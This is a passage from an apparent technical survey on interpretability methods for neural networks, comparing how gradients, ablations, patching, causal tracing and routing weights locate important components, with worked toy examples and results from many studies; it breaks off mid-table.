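Each MLP block in Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 hidden units but writes an update with 4,096 entries, so there are 3.5 times as many candidate nodes among the hidden activations. If a circuit of hidden activations has 1/100 as many nodes as a circuit of update entries, it uses 1/350 as large a share of its candidates.

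Having more candidate units makes circuits smaller only if those units are more specialized. If the same total effect is spread evenly over more units, each unit accounts for less of it, and the circuit needs more of them.

Results from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) suggest that the number of candidates is unlikely to explain a hundredfold difference by itself. An SAE is a separately trained network that rewrites a signal as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Arora and colleagues used SAEs with eight times as many features as the signal has entries, which gave more candidates than the hidden layer. With RelP, the hidden activations did about as well as the SAE features for MLP updates. In Gemma 2 2B, increasing the number of SAE features from about 16,000 to 65,000 did not significantly change circuit size. However, SAEs are trained to be sparse, so these results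 don't isolate the effect of having more units.

As another explanation, Arora and colleagues hypothesize that useful features tend to line up with individual hidden units because the nonlinearity acts on each unit separately. They say a signal with such preferred axes has a privileged basis.

No nonlinearity of this kind acts on the entries of an MLP update. If we rotated the residual stream and adjusted every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, the entries of the update would change but the model's output would stay the same.

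The small network shows how this changes the size of a circuit. In the original coordinates, block A adds (0, 2), and all of its contribution of 2 to the output comes from the second entry. If we rotate the stream by 45 degrees, the update becomes (−1.41, 1.41) and the direction that the output reads becomes (−0.71, 0.71). Two entries now contribute 1 each, so the circuit needs two nodes instead of one. Block A's hidden unit still has an activation of 1 and still contributes 2. In a stream with 4,096 entries, the effect of a single hidden unit can be spread over thousands of them.

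The axes of a real residual stream are not completely arbitrary, since massive activations recur in the same few dimensions. A direct test of the hypothesis would be to randomly rotate the hidden activations before scoring and ablating them, without changing the nonlinearity. This would keep the number of candidates the same but remove the preferred axes. If the circuits became about 100 times larger, the axes would be the main cause.

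The attribution rule had a smaller effect than the choice of signal. Arora and colleagues found the hundredfold difference using integrated gradients for both signals, so it can't come from a change of rule. Hidden activations needed somewhat larger circuits than SAE features with integrated gradients, but not with RelP. RelP also improved the faithfulness of circuits made of MLP updates or residual-stream entries.

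The rule also mattered for the edges between hidden units. Arora and colleagues started from the 1,000 highest-scoring units and compared three ways of scoring the edges between them. RelP did best when they blocked the gradient at the MLP blocks in between, so that each edge counted only direct influence. This gave more than 80% faithfulness with about 100,000 edges. If the gradient can pass through those blocks, some influence is counted twice, as in Yao and colleagues' total scores. However, no method was clearly best in their own comparison.

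### Depth of the recovered circuits

The four signals also placed the highest-scoring nodes at different depths in Llama:

| Signal | Entries per layer and token | Location of the highest-scoring nodes |
|---|---|---|
| MLP hidden activations | 14,336 | spread fairly evenly over the layers |
| MLP updates | 4,096 | highly concentrated in the last two layers |
| Attention updates | 4,096 | irregular, with unusually high scores in certain layers |
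| Residual stream | 4,096 | somewhat more in later layers |

An analyst might conclude from the MLP updates that the model computes agreement just before it produces its answer, but the hidden activations suggest that MLP blocks contribute throughout the network.

But these two signals can't disagree about how much each MLP block contributes in total. Write g for the gradient with respect to the block's update and vᵤ for the vector that hidden unit u adds per unit of activation. The change in the update between two sentences is the sum of Δhᵤ·vᵤ over the units, so

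g·Δf = Σᵤ Δhᵤ (g·vᵤ)

The left side adds up the scores of the update's entries, and the right side adds up the scores of the hidden units. The two totals are always equal when the score is the gradient times the change. They are also equal for integrated gradients if all the values in a block move together.

The difference in depth therefore comes from how each block's total is divided among its nodes. Suppose an early block and a late block each contribute a total of 2 through a single hidden unit. The early block's update spreads this total over 100 entries that score 0.02 each, while the late block's update spreads it over two entries that score 1 each. If an analyst keeps the two highest-scoring nodes, one comes from each block when the nodes are hidden activations, but both come from the late block when the nodes are update entries.

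Counting nodes is therefore a poor way to locate a computation. Summing the signed scores in each layer would give the same total for both signals, but scores of opposite sign could cancel.

Arora and colleagues found that hidden activations had a wider spread of scores than the other signals, with more extreme values. This helps explain why a few hidden units have such a large effect, since the search always selects the highest-scoring units first.

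They also examined the units in a 500-node circuit for sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars". At the subject and the preposition after it, the circuit generally included middle-layer units that respond to whether a noun is singular or plural. At the last noun, just before the verb, it included units in very late layers related to whether the verb is singular or plural. A circuit confined to the last two layers would miss the units at the subject. These interpretations are only suggestive because many of the units' automatic descriptions have no obvious connection to grammar.

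### Updates with and without a gradient

The same paper also compares a method that uses updates alone with methods that multiply a difference in updates by a gradient. Here the nodes are whole attention heads and MLP blocks in Llama 3.1, and the tasks come from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. The scores below are CMD, which penalizes any departure from the full model, so lower is better.

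| Method | Indirect object | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | Average over five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Information Flow Routes | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| Edge attribution patching, average values | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Edge attribution patching, second prompt | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| RelP | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.08 |

Information Flow Routes did much better than chance on arithmetic but worse than chance on the indirect-object task. It probably did worse there partly because it tends to select generic heads. If a head writes the same update on both of the benchmark's prompts, swapping in its values from the second prompt has no effect.

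The comparison also favors edge attribution patching, because it estimates the effect of the same replacement that the benchmark uses, whereas Information Flow Routes doesn't use the second prompt. When edge attribution patching uses average values instead of the second prompt, its error rises from 0.08 to 0.15. That is still far below 0.59, so the mismatch with the benchmark can't easily explain the whole gap. The gradient contains information about the chosen output that the updates don't.

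### Gradients with respect to weights

Several studies that compare gradients with ablation measure the norm of the loss gradient with respect to a component's weights, which is a different gradient from the one we have followed so far. This norm shows how strongly the loss would respond to a change in the weights, which is useful for training, but it doesn't show how much the component currently contributes.

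In the small network, consider the gradient of y with respect to the vector that each block adds per unit of h. It equals h multiplied by the gradient at the stream. At the starting state (4, 1), this gives:

| Block | Hidden activation h | Gradient at the stream | Length of the weight gradient | Fall in y if removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| B | 0 | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| C | 7 | (0, 1) | 7 | 0 |

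Block C ranks first by weight gradient, although removing it has no effect. It currently writes only to p, but if training gave it even a small weight on q, its activation of 7 would have a large effect on the output. The weight gradient therefore measures what the block could contribute if its weights changed.

The ranking also depends on which weights we include. If we also include each unit's two input weights for p and q, the length rises to about 8.3 for block A and stays at 7 for block C, which puts A first.

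### Layer rankings against ablation and fine-tuning

In *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?*, Abbes, Islah and colleagues (2026) used weight gradients in a comparison of whole layers. They ranked the layers of Qwen3 and Llama models by several scores and checked the rankings against two standards.

The first standard is the increase in loss from bypassing a layer, which removes the layer's update but keeps the skip connection. A larger increase means the trained model depends more on that layer.

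The second standard is how much a layer changes during fine-tuning. Abbes and colleagues fine-tuned with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them, and measured the size of the correction in each layer.

The table gives average rank correlations for the transformers, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse order.

| Score | Correlation with bypassing | Correlation with change in fine-tuning |
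|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | +0.47 | −0.66 |
| Resnorm | +0.46 | −0.89 |
| Activation norm | −0.35 | +0.84 |

The gradient norm and resnorm agree moderately with bypassing, while the activation norm tends to give the opposite order. The signs are reversed in the second column, which shows where an optimizer stores new information. A layer could carry a lot of information in the finished model without needing to change much for a new task, so the strong correlation of +0.84 in that column doesn't make the activation norm a good measure of flow.

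The name "resnorm" is misleading, since it has nothing to do with the size of a residual update. It comes from Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Guiding Layer Placement in Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, where "residual" means the part of the model's error that fine-tuning a layer could correct. In practice, they estimate it as

resnorm = average length of the weight gradient / √(average squared length of the layer's features)

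The features are the values that would be the inputs to the added LoRA weights. Resnorm divides by the size of these features, so it will often rank layers in the opposite order from activation size. For example, if two layers both have a weight gradient of 6 and feature lengths of 2 and 3, their resnorms are 3 and 2. The opposite signs in the table are therefore partly a result of the definitions.

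Depth could explain much of the rest. Bypassing generally does the most damage in early layers, whereas fine-tuning mostly changes late ones. Any score that rises with depth will therefore correlate negatively with bypassing damage and positively with fine-tuning changes. The residual stream tends to grow with depth, so the activation norm may reflect little more than a layer's position. Comparing layers at similar depths, or including depth as one of the scores, would help to check this.

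The conflict between the two standards also varies a lot between models. The correlation between the standards averaged −0.39 across the eight transformers with up to 14 billion parameters, ranging from −0.74 in Llama 3.2 1B to −0.06 in Qwen3 14B. It was slightly above zero in Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B. It averaged +0.24 in Mamba models, which carry information between tokens through a running state instead of attention.

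Abbes and colleagues checked whether the negative correlations came from the first layer or from using LoRA. The first layer accounted for an average of 62% of the total damage from bypassing, but leaving it out only changed the correlation from −0.39 to −0.35. When they fine-tuned all the weights instead of using LoRA, the correlations kept the same sign in all 13 models they retrained.

A third check, which compared only the MLP blocks or only the attention blocks, was less reassuring. The correlations remained negative in Llama 3.1 8B, at −0.27 for the MLP blocks and −0.58 for the attention blocks, but in Qwen3 8B they were +0.15 and −0.07. At least in Qwen3 8B, the conflict between the two standards depends on which part of a layer the analyst measures.

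Abbes and colleagues also derive a first-order formula for the effect of bypassing a layer, which multiplies the layer's update by the gradient that reaches it through all later layers. Attribution patching uses the same product, but none of the three scores in the table does. The gradient norm and resnorm use gradients with respect to weights, and the activation norm uses no gradient. Their moderate agreement with bypassing is therefore little evidence of how well the product would predict its effect.

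*Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026) gives a second example of layer rankings that disagree. In all three of its original models, a layer's sensitivity score correlated negatively with the effect of patching that layer. The gradient norm also did not consistently predict where LoRA would help, with a correlation of +0.54 in one model and −0.71 and −0.59 in the other two. In a fourth model, Qwen-7B, the gradient norm and a measure based on the weights both favored layers 8 to 11, which turned out to be the worst group to adapt. The Qwen-7B result again concerns learning, but it shows that a correlation found in a few models can fail in another.

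### Overrated and underrated components

In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) compared weight gradients with ablation in much smaller transformers. Each had four layers of four attention heads and one MLP block, or 20 components in total. Ye trained them to reverse or sort lists of three to seven integers, then tested them on lists of eight to eleven.

For each component, Ye computed the average length of the loss gradient with respect to some of its weights, adjusted for the number of weights. For attention heads, these were the weights that determine what information a head moves, not where it attends. Ye then replaced each component's output with its average value and measured the fall in accuracy.

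The two rankings agreed fairly well on reversal, with an average correlation of 0.72 over nine trained networks. On sorting, the average was only 0.27 over ten networks, and individual results ranged from −0.18 to 0.64. Replacing outputs with zero instead of their mean gave similar correlations, 0.73 for reversal and 0.34 for sorting.

On the sorting task, gradients tended to overrate heads in the second layer and underrate heads in the fourth. The average gradient length was 0.172 in the second layer and 0.052 in the fourth, so a head's layer strongly affected its rank. Ye calls the overrated components "Gradient Bloats" and the underrated ones "Hidden Heroes".

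The ablations don't consistently support the labels' implication that overrated components are dispensable and underrated ones essential. On the reversal task, removing the two most underrated components lowered accuracy by 36.4 percentage points, compared with 10.1 for the two most overrated. On sorting, removing the underrated pair lowered accuracy by only 13.9 points, compared with 25.4 for the overrated pair. The reversal result is also not fully independent evidence, because Ye used the ablation results to decide which components were underrated.

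Ye attributes the sorting result to redundancy. Several components can do the same job, so removing one has little effect as long as the others remain. Removing a single overrated component lowered accuracy by 3.1 points on average, while removing them together lowered it by 43.8 points. If this explanation is right, the high gradient scores were correct for the components as a group, and ablating them one at a time understated their importance.

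Ye describes the joint effect as 14 times greater than expected from the individual results, but this compares removing a whole group with removing one component. Ye counted 35 overrated attention heads across the ten sorting networks, or 3.5 per network. Adding up 3.5 individual effects gives about 11 points, so the joint effect is closer to four times their sum. That is still substantial evidence of redundancy. The joint fall ranged from 10 to 73 points.

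The disagreement in Ye's results therefore has several possible causes. The gradients are with respect to weights, they are systematically larger in early layers, and the one-at-a-time ablations miss redundancy. A comparison with gradient times update on the same networks would help separate these causes.

### Choosing attention heads by size, direction or both

Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) studied a similar choice in a classifier that detects prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in the text given to a language model. The classifier is a version of DeBERTa, a 12-layer transformer. The test set contained 30,000 prompts, about a third of them attacks.

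Each attention head received three scores. The size score estimates the head's share of its layer's attention update, using the same measure of closeness as Information Flow Routes. The direction score projects the head's update onto the difference between the "injection" and "benign" outputs, as in direct logit attribution. The combined score is the product of the two, weighted by the layer's share of the total attention contribution.

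Bouger and colleagues used each score to choose six heads that were important when the classifier correctly detected attacks, and six that were important when it correctly accepted benign prompts. They then removed each set of heads. F1, which combines the share of attacks detected with the share of alarms that are correct, fell by these amounts:

| Prompts used to choose the heads | Score | Fall in F1 | Fall in attacks detected | Fall in benign prompts accepted |
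|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detected attacks | Combined | 0.014 | 257 | −50 |
| Detected attacks | Direction | 0.009 | 161 | −32 |
| Detected attacks | Size | 0.007 | 117 | −8 |
| Accepted benign prompts | Combined | 0.009 | 138 | 9 |
| Accepted benign prompts | Direction | 0.015 | 273 | −47 |
| Accepted benign prompts | Size | 0.009 | 130 | 8 |

The combined score found the most influential heads for detected attacks, but direction alone did so for benign prompts. Size alone never did better than the other two. The differences are small, since even the most damaging removal made the classifier miss only 273 more of about 10,000 attacks.

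Removing the heads chosen for benign prompts also had little effect on benign prompts. When the heads were chosen with the direction score, removing them made the classifier accept 47 more benign prompts and miss 273 more attacks, so they mattered mostly for attacks. Removing six random heads for comparison would show how much of this damage occurs regardless of which heads are removed.

The direction score partly measures size, because a projection grows with the length of the update. Multiplying it by the size score therefore counts size twice, which may be why the combined score was not consistently better. The calculation also treats the final state as a plain sum of updates, although DeBERTa normalizes the residual stream after each block.

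### Disagreements that recur

In several of these comparisons, the size of a signal poorly predicts its effect on a chosen output. Edin and colleagues found that Information Flow Routes did much worse than gradient-based methods on one benchmark measure, and Arora and colleagues found the same on another. Bouger and colleagues' results are weak evidence for the same conclusion. The negative correlation between activation norm and bypassing is also consistent with it, but depth may explain that correlation.

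Weight gradients correlate positively but unreliably with ablation results. The correlation was 0.47 in large language models, and 0.72 and 0.27 in Ye's small networks. In both studies, gradients tended to favor early layers. This helped them match the ablation results in the large models, where bypassing early layers does the most damage, but not in Ye's sorting networks, where gradients underrated many heads in the last layer. A moderate correlation in one set of models may therefore reflect where the important layers happen to be.

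Ye's joint removals showed redundancy, as did the backup heads in GPT-2 Small and the attention scores that Edin and colleagues could remove one at a time without changing a head's output. In such cases, a gradient and a single ablation can disagree because the ablation is misleading, not the gradient.

Only one study has shown an advantage of hidden activations over MLP updates. The advantage held in three models and with two attribution rules, but it was tested only on subject–verb agreement. Other researchers, including Yao and colleagues in Pythia-1B, have found small circuits of hidden units, but they did not run the same search on the updates. The evidence for the difference in depth comes only from Llama. The evidence for the opposition between bypassing and fine-tuning also comes mainly from one study, and the opposition nearly disappears in the largest transformers that Abbes and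 colleagues tested.

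## Checking a pathway by intervention

When two signals suggest that different components matter, researchers usually use ablation or patching to check. The measured effect of these interventions includes all downstream computation, whereas a score from a single run can only estimate that effect. But the experimenter still has to choose which signal to change, where to change it and what to replace it with, and different choices can also make different components look important.

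### States, updates and single links

The broadest intervention replaces the whole residual stream at one token position with its value from another run. This overwrites the input embedding and everything earlier blocks wrote there. A narrower intervention replaces one block's update. *Beyond Importance* (Guo, Du and Chen, 2026) points out that this changes only that block's contribution and leaves intact whatever the skip connection carries. Path patching is narrower still, because it replaces the update only in the input to one later block and so tests only the link between those two blocks.

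Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, give the formula for patching the link from layer i to layer j:

patched inputⱼ = inputⱼ − outputᵢ + corrupted outputᵢ

Here outputᵢ is the sender's update in the current run, and the corrupted output is its update on an altered prompt. In their software, a layer's input is the residual stream itself, so editing it directly would also change the input to later layers. They therefore patch a copy of the stream.

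In the small network, removing block A's update everywhere lowers y from 3 to 1. Removing it only from block C's input leaves y at 3. Block C then receives (4, 1) instead of (4, 3) and adds (5, 0) instead of (7, 0), but y doesn't depend on p, so the signal from A to C never reaches the output.

Patching shows the same differences. The patches in the table insert signals from the run with p = 6, where y is 13, into the run with p = 4, where y is 3.

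| Signal taken from the run with p = 6 | y |
|---|---|
| Whole state after A, after B or after C | 13 |
| A's update | 13 |
| B's update | 9 |
| C's update | 3 |
| A's update, only in what B reads | 9 |
| A's update, only in the final state | 7 |
| A's update, only in what C reads | 3 |

Replacing the whole state has the full effect at every depth, even after block C, which contributes nothing to y. This confirms that the information is present but doesn't show which block put it there. State patching is more informative in a language model, where it usually replaces the stream at only one token position. If the effect disappears after a certain layer, the network has probably already copied the information to another position.

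Ensign and Garriga-Alonso's results also depended on the signal. They studied a 48-layer Mamba model on the indirect-object task. Layers 0 and 39 stood out both when they replaced a layer's input and when they set its update to zero. They then corrupted only the route by which layers move information between tokens, and looked for small sets of layers that restored about 90% accuracy when given back their original values. Layer 39 was in every set, but layer 0 was in only 18% of them. Layer 0 therefore seems to matter mainly for processing each token separately.

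### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) made state and update patching widely known with *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. Their method, causal tracing, looks for the place where a language model recalls a fact. It adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject, which usually destroys the correct answer, and then restores one internal signal to its value from the clean run. The effect of restoring a signal v is

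p(correct answer | noised subject, v restored) − p(correct answer | noised subject)

Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model GPT-J assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding noise lowers this to 0.001. Experimenters often restore several neighboring layers at once, ten in this example, so the method usually can't narrow a fact down to one layer.

The layers with strong effects depended on what Meng and colleagues restored. Restoring whole states had strong effects at two sites, the subject's last token up to the middle layers and the prompt's last token in late layers. Restoring MLP updates mattered mainly at the first site, and restoring attention updates mainly at the second. These results are compatible, because MLP blocks could retrieve the fact at the subject and attention could then move it to the end of the prompt.

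Meng and colleagues also restored a state while holding either later MLP updates or later attention updates at their noised values, which blocks the paths through those updates. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) repeats these experiments on Gemma 2 2B and uses the difference between the two results to choose layers 3–10 for editing facts.

### Tracing and editing

That use of causal tracing assumes that the layers where a fact appears are also the best ones to edit. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this assumption on 652 facts that GPT-J could state correctly. They edited each fact with Meng and colleagues' method, ROME, which makes a small change to the last matrix of one MLP block so that the model gives a chosen false answer. They then compared the success of each edit with the tracing effect for that fact at that layer.

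At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%.

Some of that 94.7% probably comes from the last layer, the only one tested where ROME's average score was 96% or lower. Nearly all edits at the other layers succeeded, so there was little variation left for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues found the same lack of a relationship with other editing methods, models and measures of success. They also made the edit as similar to tracing as possible by adding noise to the subject and training the layer to restore the correct answer. Tracing predicted the success of these edits, but the choice of layer still predicted it much better.

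Editing and tracing results can differ for the same reason that weight gradients and ablation results can. Editing depends on what a block could write if its weights changed, while tracing measures the effect of restoring the block's current signal. In the small network, making block C add 2/7 to q per unit of h would raise y from 3 to 5, although C currently contributes nothing to y.

Later studies mostly agree that tracing is an unreliable guide to editing. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Across layers, the correlation between tracing effects and editing success was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream. Gradient-based scores and the removal of MLP blocks agreed with tracing in both models, so faulty tracing is unlikely to explain the weak correlation in Dream. The difference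 is that editing worked across a wider range of layers in Dream.

The traced layer can also shift with the wording. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris to layer 16 in one sentence, layer 12 in another and layer 20 in a third. Three sentences are a small sample, and one is a much less direct prompt for the location than the others.

Some editing methods now choose layers in other ways. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) uses gradients for both the old and the new answer. Others still rely on tracing, including *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026). In that paper, tracing effects in GPT-J peaked at layers 2–4 for formulas and descriptions of a rule, and at layers 13–15 for specific instances of it.

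The choice may not matter much in practice. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares three ways of choosing layers to edit in Gemma 3. Edits succeeded 94.8% of the time in the last three layers, 95.2% in layers chosen by tracing and 96.0% in layers chosen separately for each input. Tracing had a larger advantage over the last three layers on a finer-grained test of generalization, scoring 75.0% against 70.9%.

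### Self-repair

Removing a component can also understate its contribution, because other components may make up for the loss. Suppose we replace block B in the small network with one that has z = 2.5 − q and adds (0, 1) per unit of h. In the normal run, A raises q to 3, so B stays closed and y is still 3. Without A, q is only 1, so B opens with z = 1.5 and adds 1.5, and y falls only from 3 to 2.5.

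| Blocks removed | y |
|---|---|
| None | 3 |
| A | 2.5 |
| B | 3 |
| A and B | 1 |

Removing A lowers the output by 0.5, although A contributes 2. The first-order removal rule also gives 2, because B's gradient is zero while B is closed. Both numbers are correct, because A supplied 2 of the output in this run, but the rest of the network makes up 1.5 when A is removed.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found such compensation in a language model answering factual questions. Ablating one attention layer made another contribute more. They were surprised to find this in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and so encourages backups to develop.

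*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extended the evidence to individual attention heads and ordinary text. For each head in Pythia-1B, it examined the 2% of tokens where the head had the largest direct effect on the correct word's logit. Ablating many of the heads in later layers lowered that logit by less than the head's direct effect, because the rest of the model made up for part of the loss. The amount of repair varied from token to token.

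Backups are hard to find by removing components one at a time, as block B shows. *Conditional Co-Ablation* tested this with eight known backup heads in GPT-2 Small. When heads were ranked by the effect of removing each one alone, a backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head only 60% of the time. This rose to 94% when heads were ranked by how much that effect grew after the main heads were removed.

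### Backups and counterweights

A network can appear to repair itself without any component switching on. With block D, the eraser from earlier, y is 1 whether or not A is present, because D cancels A's contribution when A is present and stops cancelling it when A is removed.

*Copy Suppression* (2023) provides evidence for this kind of release in GPT-2 Small. It studied two attention heads that lower a name's score when the model is about to predict it. Ablating the heads that copy the correct name to the output left these two heads with less to suppress, which accounted for 39% of the self-repair.

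Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair generally works this way. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, pairing each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two MLP neurons, which they call the core, accounted for 53–57% of the total effect on the answer.

They then moved the core's activation gradually from its normal value toward its value on the paired statement. Their scale, λ, is 1 at the normal value, 0 halfway and −1 at the paired value. At each step, they measured how much 81 later components supported the correct answer. For most of them, the contribution E followed a straight line:

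E(λ) = own + γλ

Suppose own is 1 and γ is −3. The component's contribution is −2 in the normal run, 1 at the halfway point and 4 at the paired value. These values lie on a straight line, which shows that the component responded to the core throughout. An experimenter who compared only the first two values would see the component change from opposing the answer to supporting it, and might wrongly conclude that it had switched on.

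Of the 81 components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of those, which Ahmad and colleagues call counterweights. Lines fitted at three values of λ also predicted the contributions at two values in between, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. The contribution of a backup like the modified block B would instead stay flat until q fell below 2.5, and then rise.

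The results are good evidence for counterweights on this task, but they don't show that counterweights explain all self-repair. Ahmad and colleagues chose components connected with words such as "true" and "false", and the straight line holds only between the two natural values of the core. In GPT-2 Small's indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test were counterweights, and the other three remain unexplained.

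*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* attributed part of the effect to normalization, because removing a component can shrink the stream and make the remaining signals relatively larger. Ahmad and colleagues found that normalization explained at most 4.5% of the changes they checked. Most of the backup effect also remained in the frozen-scale test in *Conditional Co-Ablation*.

If counterweights are common, a gradient should often handle self-repair better than direct logit attribution does, as it did with block D. But a gradient can't detect a closed backup such as the modified block B.

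### Zero, mean and resampled replacements

Researchers usually replace a removed signal with zero, an average over many inputs or its value from another prompt, which they call resampling. Ahmad and colleagues show that these are different amounts of the same intervention. If a is the core's normal activation and a′ its activation on the paired prompt, a replacement value v corresponds to

λ = 2(m − v)/(a′ − a), where m = (a + a′)/2

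Suppose a is 3 and a′ is 1. Replacing the activation with the average of 2 gives λ = 0, which removes the difference between the two prompts. Replacing it with zero gives λ = −2, which is past the value for the opposite answer, so it pushes the model toward that answer instead of leaving it neutral.

An average isn't always neutral either. For another pair, with activations of 2.6 and 2.4, the same average of 2 gives λ = −5 because the activations differ by only 0.2. The replacement value is the same for both pairs, but the change is much larger for the second pair relative to the difference between its activations.

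Guo and colleagues compared replacing the same update with zero and with a resampled value, using 500 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 Small. They measured the effect as the average squared change in the output divided by twice the output's normal variance. The first MLP block ranked 1st of the 24 attention and MLP blocks under resampling, 9th under zero replacement, 11th under direct logit attribution and 13th under a gradient-based method.

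In one example, the prompt was "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", and the replacement came from a prompt about where the Cologne Carnival takes place. The correct answer, "Yahoo", fell from first to 95th place. Guo and colleagues think the block's update at this position mainly reflects the relation, the kind of fact the prompt asks for. The average effect was 0.214 when both the subject and the relation differed between prompts, 0.172 when only the relation differed, and 0.081 when only the subject differed. In the ninth attention layer (counting from zero), however, keeping the same subject reduced the effect much more than keeping the same relation.

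Resampling an update can have a larger effect than setting it to zero because the new value can give later blocks wrong information, whereas zero only removes information. A larger effect therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model depends more on the original update. In the original small network, removing A's update changes y by 2, while replacing it with the update from the run with p = 6 changes y by 10. Resampling can help show what kind of information a block carries, but the size of the effect depends on which prompt supplies the replacement.

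Any large enough change may also do damage simply by disturbing the network. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) controls for this in an image model by comparing each ablation with a disturbance of the same size at the same place but unrelated to what the block computed. How much other blocks compensated depended on what the ablation removed, not just on the size of the disturbance.

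### Removing a shared normalization path

An ablation can also remove more than the component it is meant to test. *Beyond receptive fields* (Tian, 2026) studies convolutional networks that label every position in a long sequence, for example with the ancestry of each part of a chromosome. A convolution reads only nearby positions, so designers add blocks to extend the network's reach. But some normalization layers calculate their mean and standard deviation across the whole sequence, which gives every position a summary of all the others.

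For example, if four positions contain 1, 1, 1 and 5, subtracting their mean gives −1, −1, −1 and 3. If the last value changes to 1, all four results become 0. The results at the first three positions changed because the value at the fourth did, even though no convolution connects them.

A method that drops every link below a threshold would lose this whole path. With thousands of positions, the gradient from any one position to another is tiny, about 0.00003 times the direct gradient in Tian's main example. But adding the same amount to every position leaves the normalized values unchanged, so the gradients into each position must add up to zero. The tiny gradients together are therefore as large as the direct one.

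Tian removed all the blocks that extended the network's reach, including their normalization layers, and compared the resulting loss of accuracy with that of a network trained without those blocks from the start.

| Normalization | Loss from ablation | Loss after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Separate for each position | 43.7 points | 37.4 points |
| BatchNorm, fixed after training | 46.6 points | 36.9 points |
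| InstanceNorm, across the sequence | 41.7 points | 4.2 points |
| GroupNorm, across the sequence | 41.0 points | 4.5 points |

Only normalization across the sequence produced a large gap between ablation and retraining. The retrained network learned to use the summary from its remaining normalization layers, but the ablated network could not adapt. With GroupNorm, the loss after ablation was 8.3 times the loss after retraining, averaged over five levels of difficulty. On real human DNA, the ratio was 16.1.

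Tian concludes that ablation overstates the contribution of the removed blocks. This is true if the question is whether the task requires their longer reach. But the trained network depended on what the ablation removed, and a retrained network may use a different pathway, so retraining can't show how information flowed through the original. Attributing the entire loss to the convolutions is a mistake. To separate their effect from that of normalization, Tian recommends repeating the comparison with normalization that doesn't combine positions.

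This particular problem doesn't affect ordinary transformers, which normalize each token separately, or ResNets that use fixed BatchNorm statistics.

### When a model has explicit routing weights

Some newer networks seem to avoid the choice of signal by making the flow between layers explicit. With Attention Residuals, each attention or MLP block receives a weighted average of earlier states instead of a running sum. The network computes the weights for each input with a softmax, so an analyst can read them directly. Block Attention Residuals use less memory by averaging over summaries of groups of layers.

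*When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (Javadov, 2026) tested whether these weights match causal importance. The model had 28 layers and 0.6 billion parameters, and its task was to find the value paired with a name in a short list. For each source of information, Javadov set the weight to zero, scaled up the other weights so that they still added up to one, and measured the effect as the fall in the log-probability of the correct answer.

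| Source | Weight in attention | Effect in attention | Weight in MLP | Effect in MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input embedding | 0.195 | 0.13 | 0.228 | 6.38 |
| Current group of layers | 0.338 | 2.44 | 0.603 | 1.25 |
| Previous group | 0.099 | 0.02 | 0.085 | 0.06 |
| Older groups | 0.368 | 1.89 | 0.083 | −0.19 |

The group with the largest weight did not have the largest effect in either type of block. In the MLP blocks, the current group had more than twice the weight of the input embedding but only a fifth of its effect. The previous group had about 9% of the weight and no detectable effect.

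The weights could still help an analyst decide what to test first. In both types of block, the two sources with the largest weights also had the two largest effects, though in the opposite order.

Averaging may explain some of the mismatch. The weights in the table are averages over all layers, while nearly all of the embedding's effect came from MLP blocks in the first third of the model. Like ordinary attention weights, these weights also don't measure how large a state is or what later blocks do with it. Removing one source increases the other weights, so a source can appear unimportant if the others contain the same information.

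Javadov also loaded a standard model into the same architecture, with weights set by a fixed formula. These weights matched causal effects better, since the current group had 84% of the weight and was the only source whose removal mattered. But they were the same for every prompt, so they couldn't show how the model handled a particular prompt. They were also the same in attention and MLP blocks, although removing the current group had an effect of 2.64 in attention and 8.82 in the MLPs.

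Javadov concludes that routing weights cannot reveal a mechanism unless they are part of training, and that even then they only suggest hypotheses. The evidence comes from one model of each kind, tested on 200 artificial prompts. The trained model answered 54% correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

### Consistency and specificity

A circuit may not explain a behavior even if removing the circuit destroys that behavior, because the same components might be necessary for everything the model does. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this on six tasks and five language models, and also checked whether a circuit stays the same across examples of a task.

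They scored components with two methods, EAP-IG and RelP, and kept the top 10% for each example. A task's circuit consisted of the components selected in at least half of its 1,000 examples. They did this once for whole attention heads and MLP blocks and once for individual MLP hidden units.

| Measure | Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG / RelP | Hidden units, EAP-IG / RelP |
|---|---|---|
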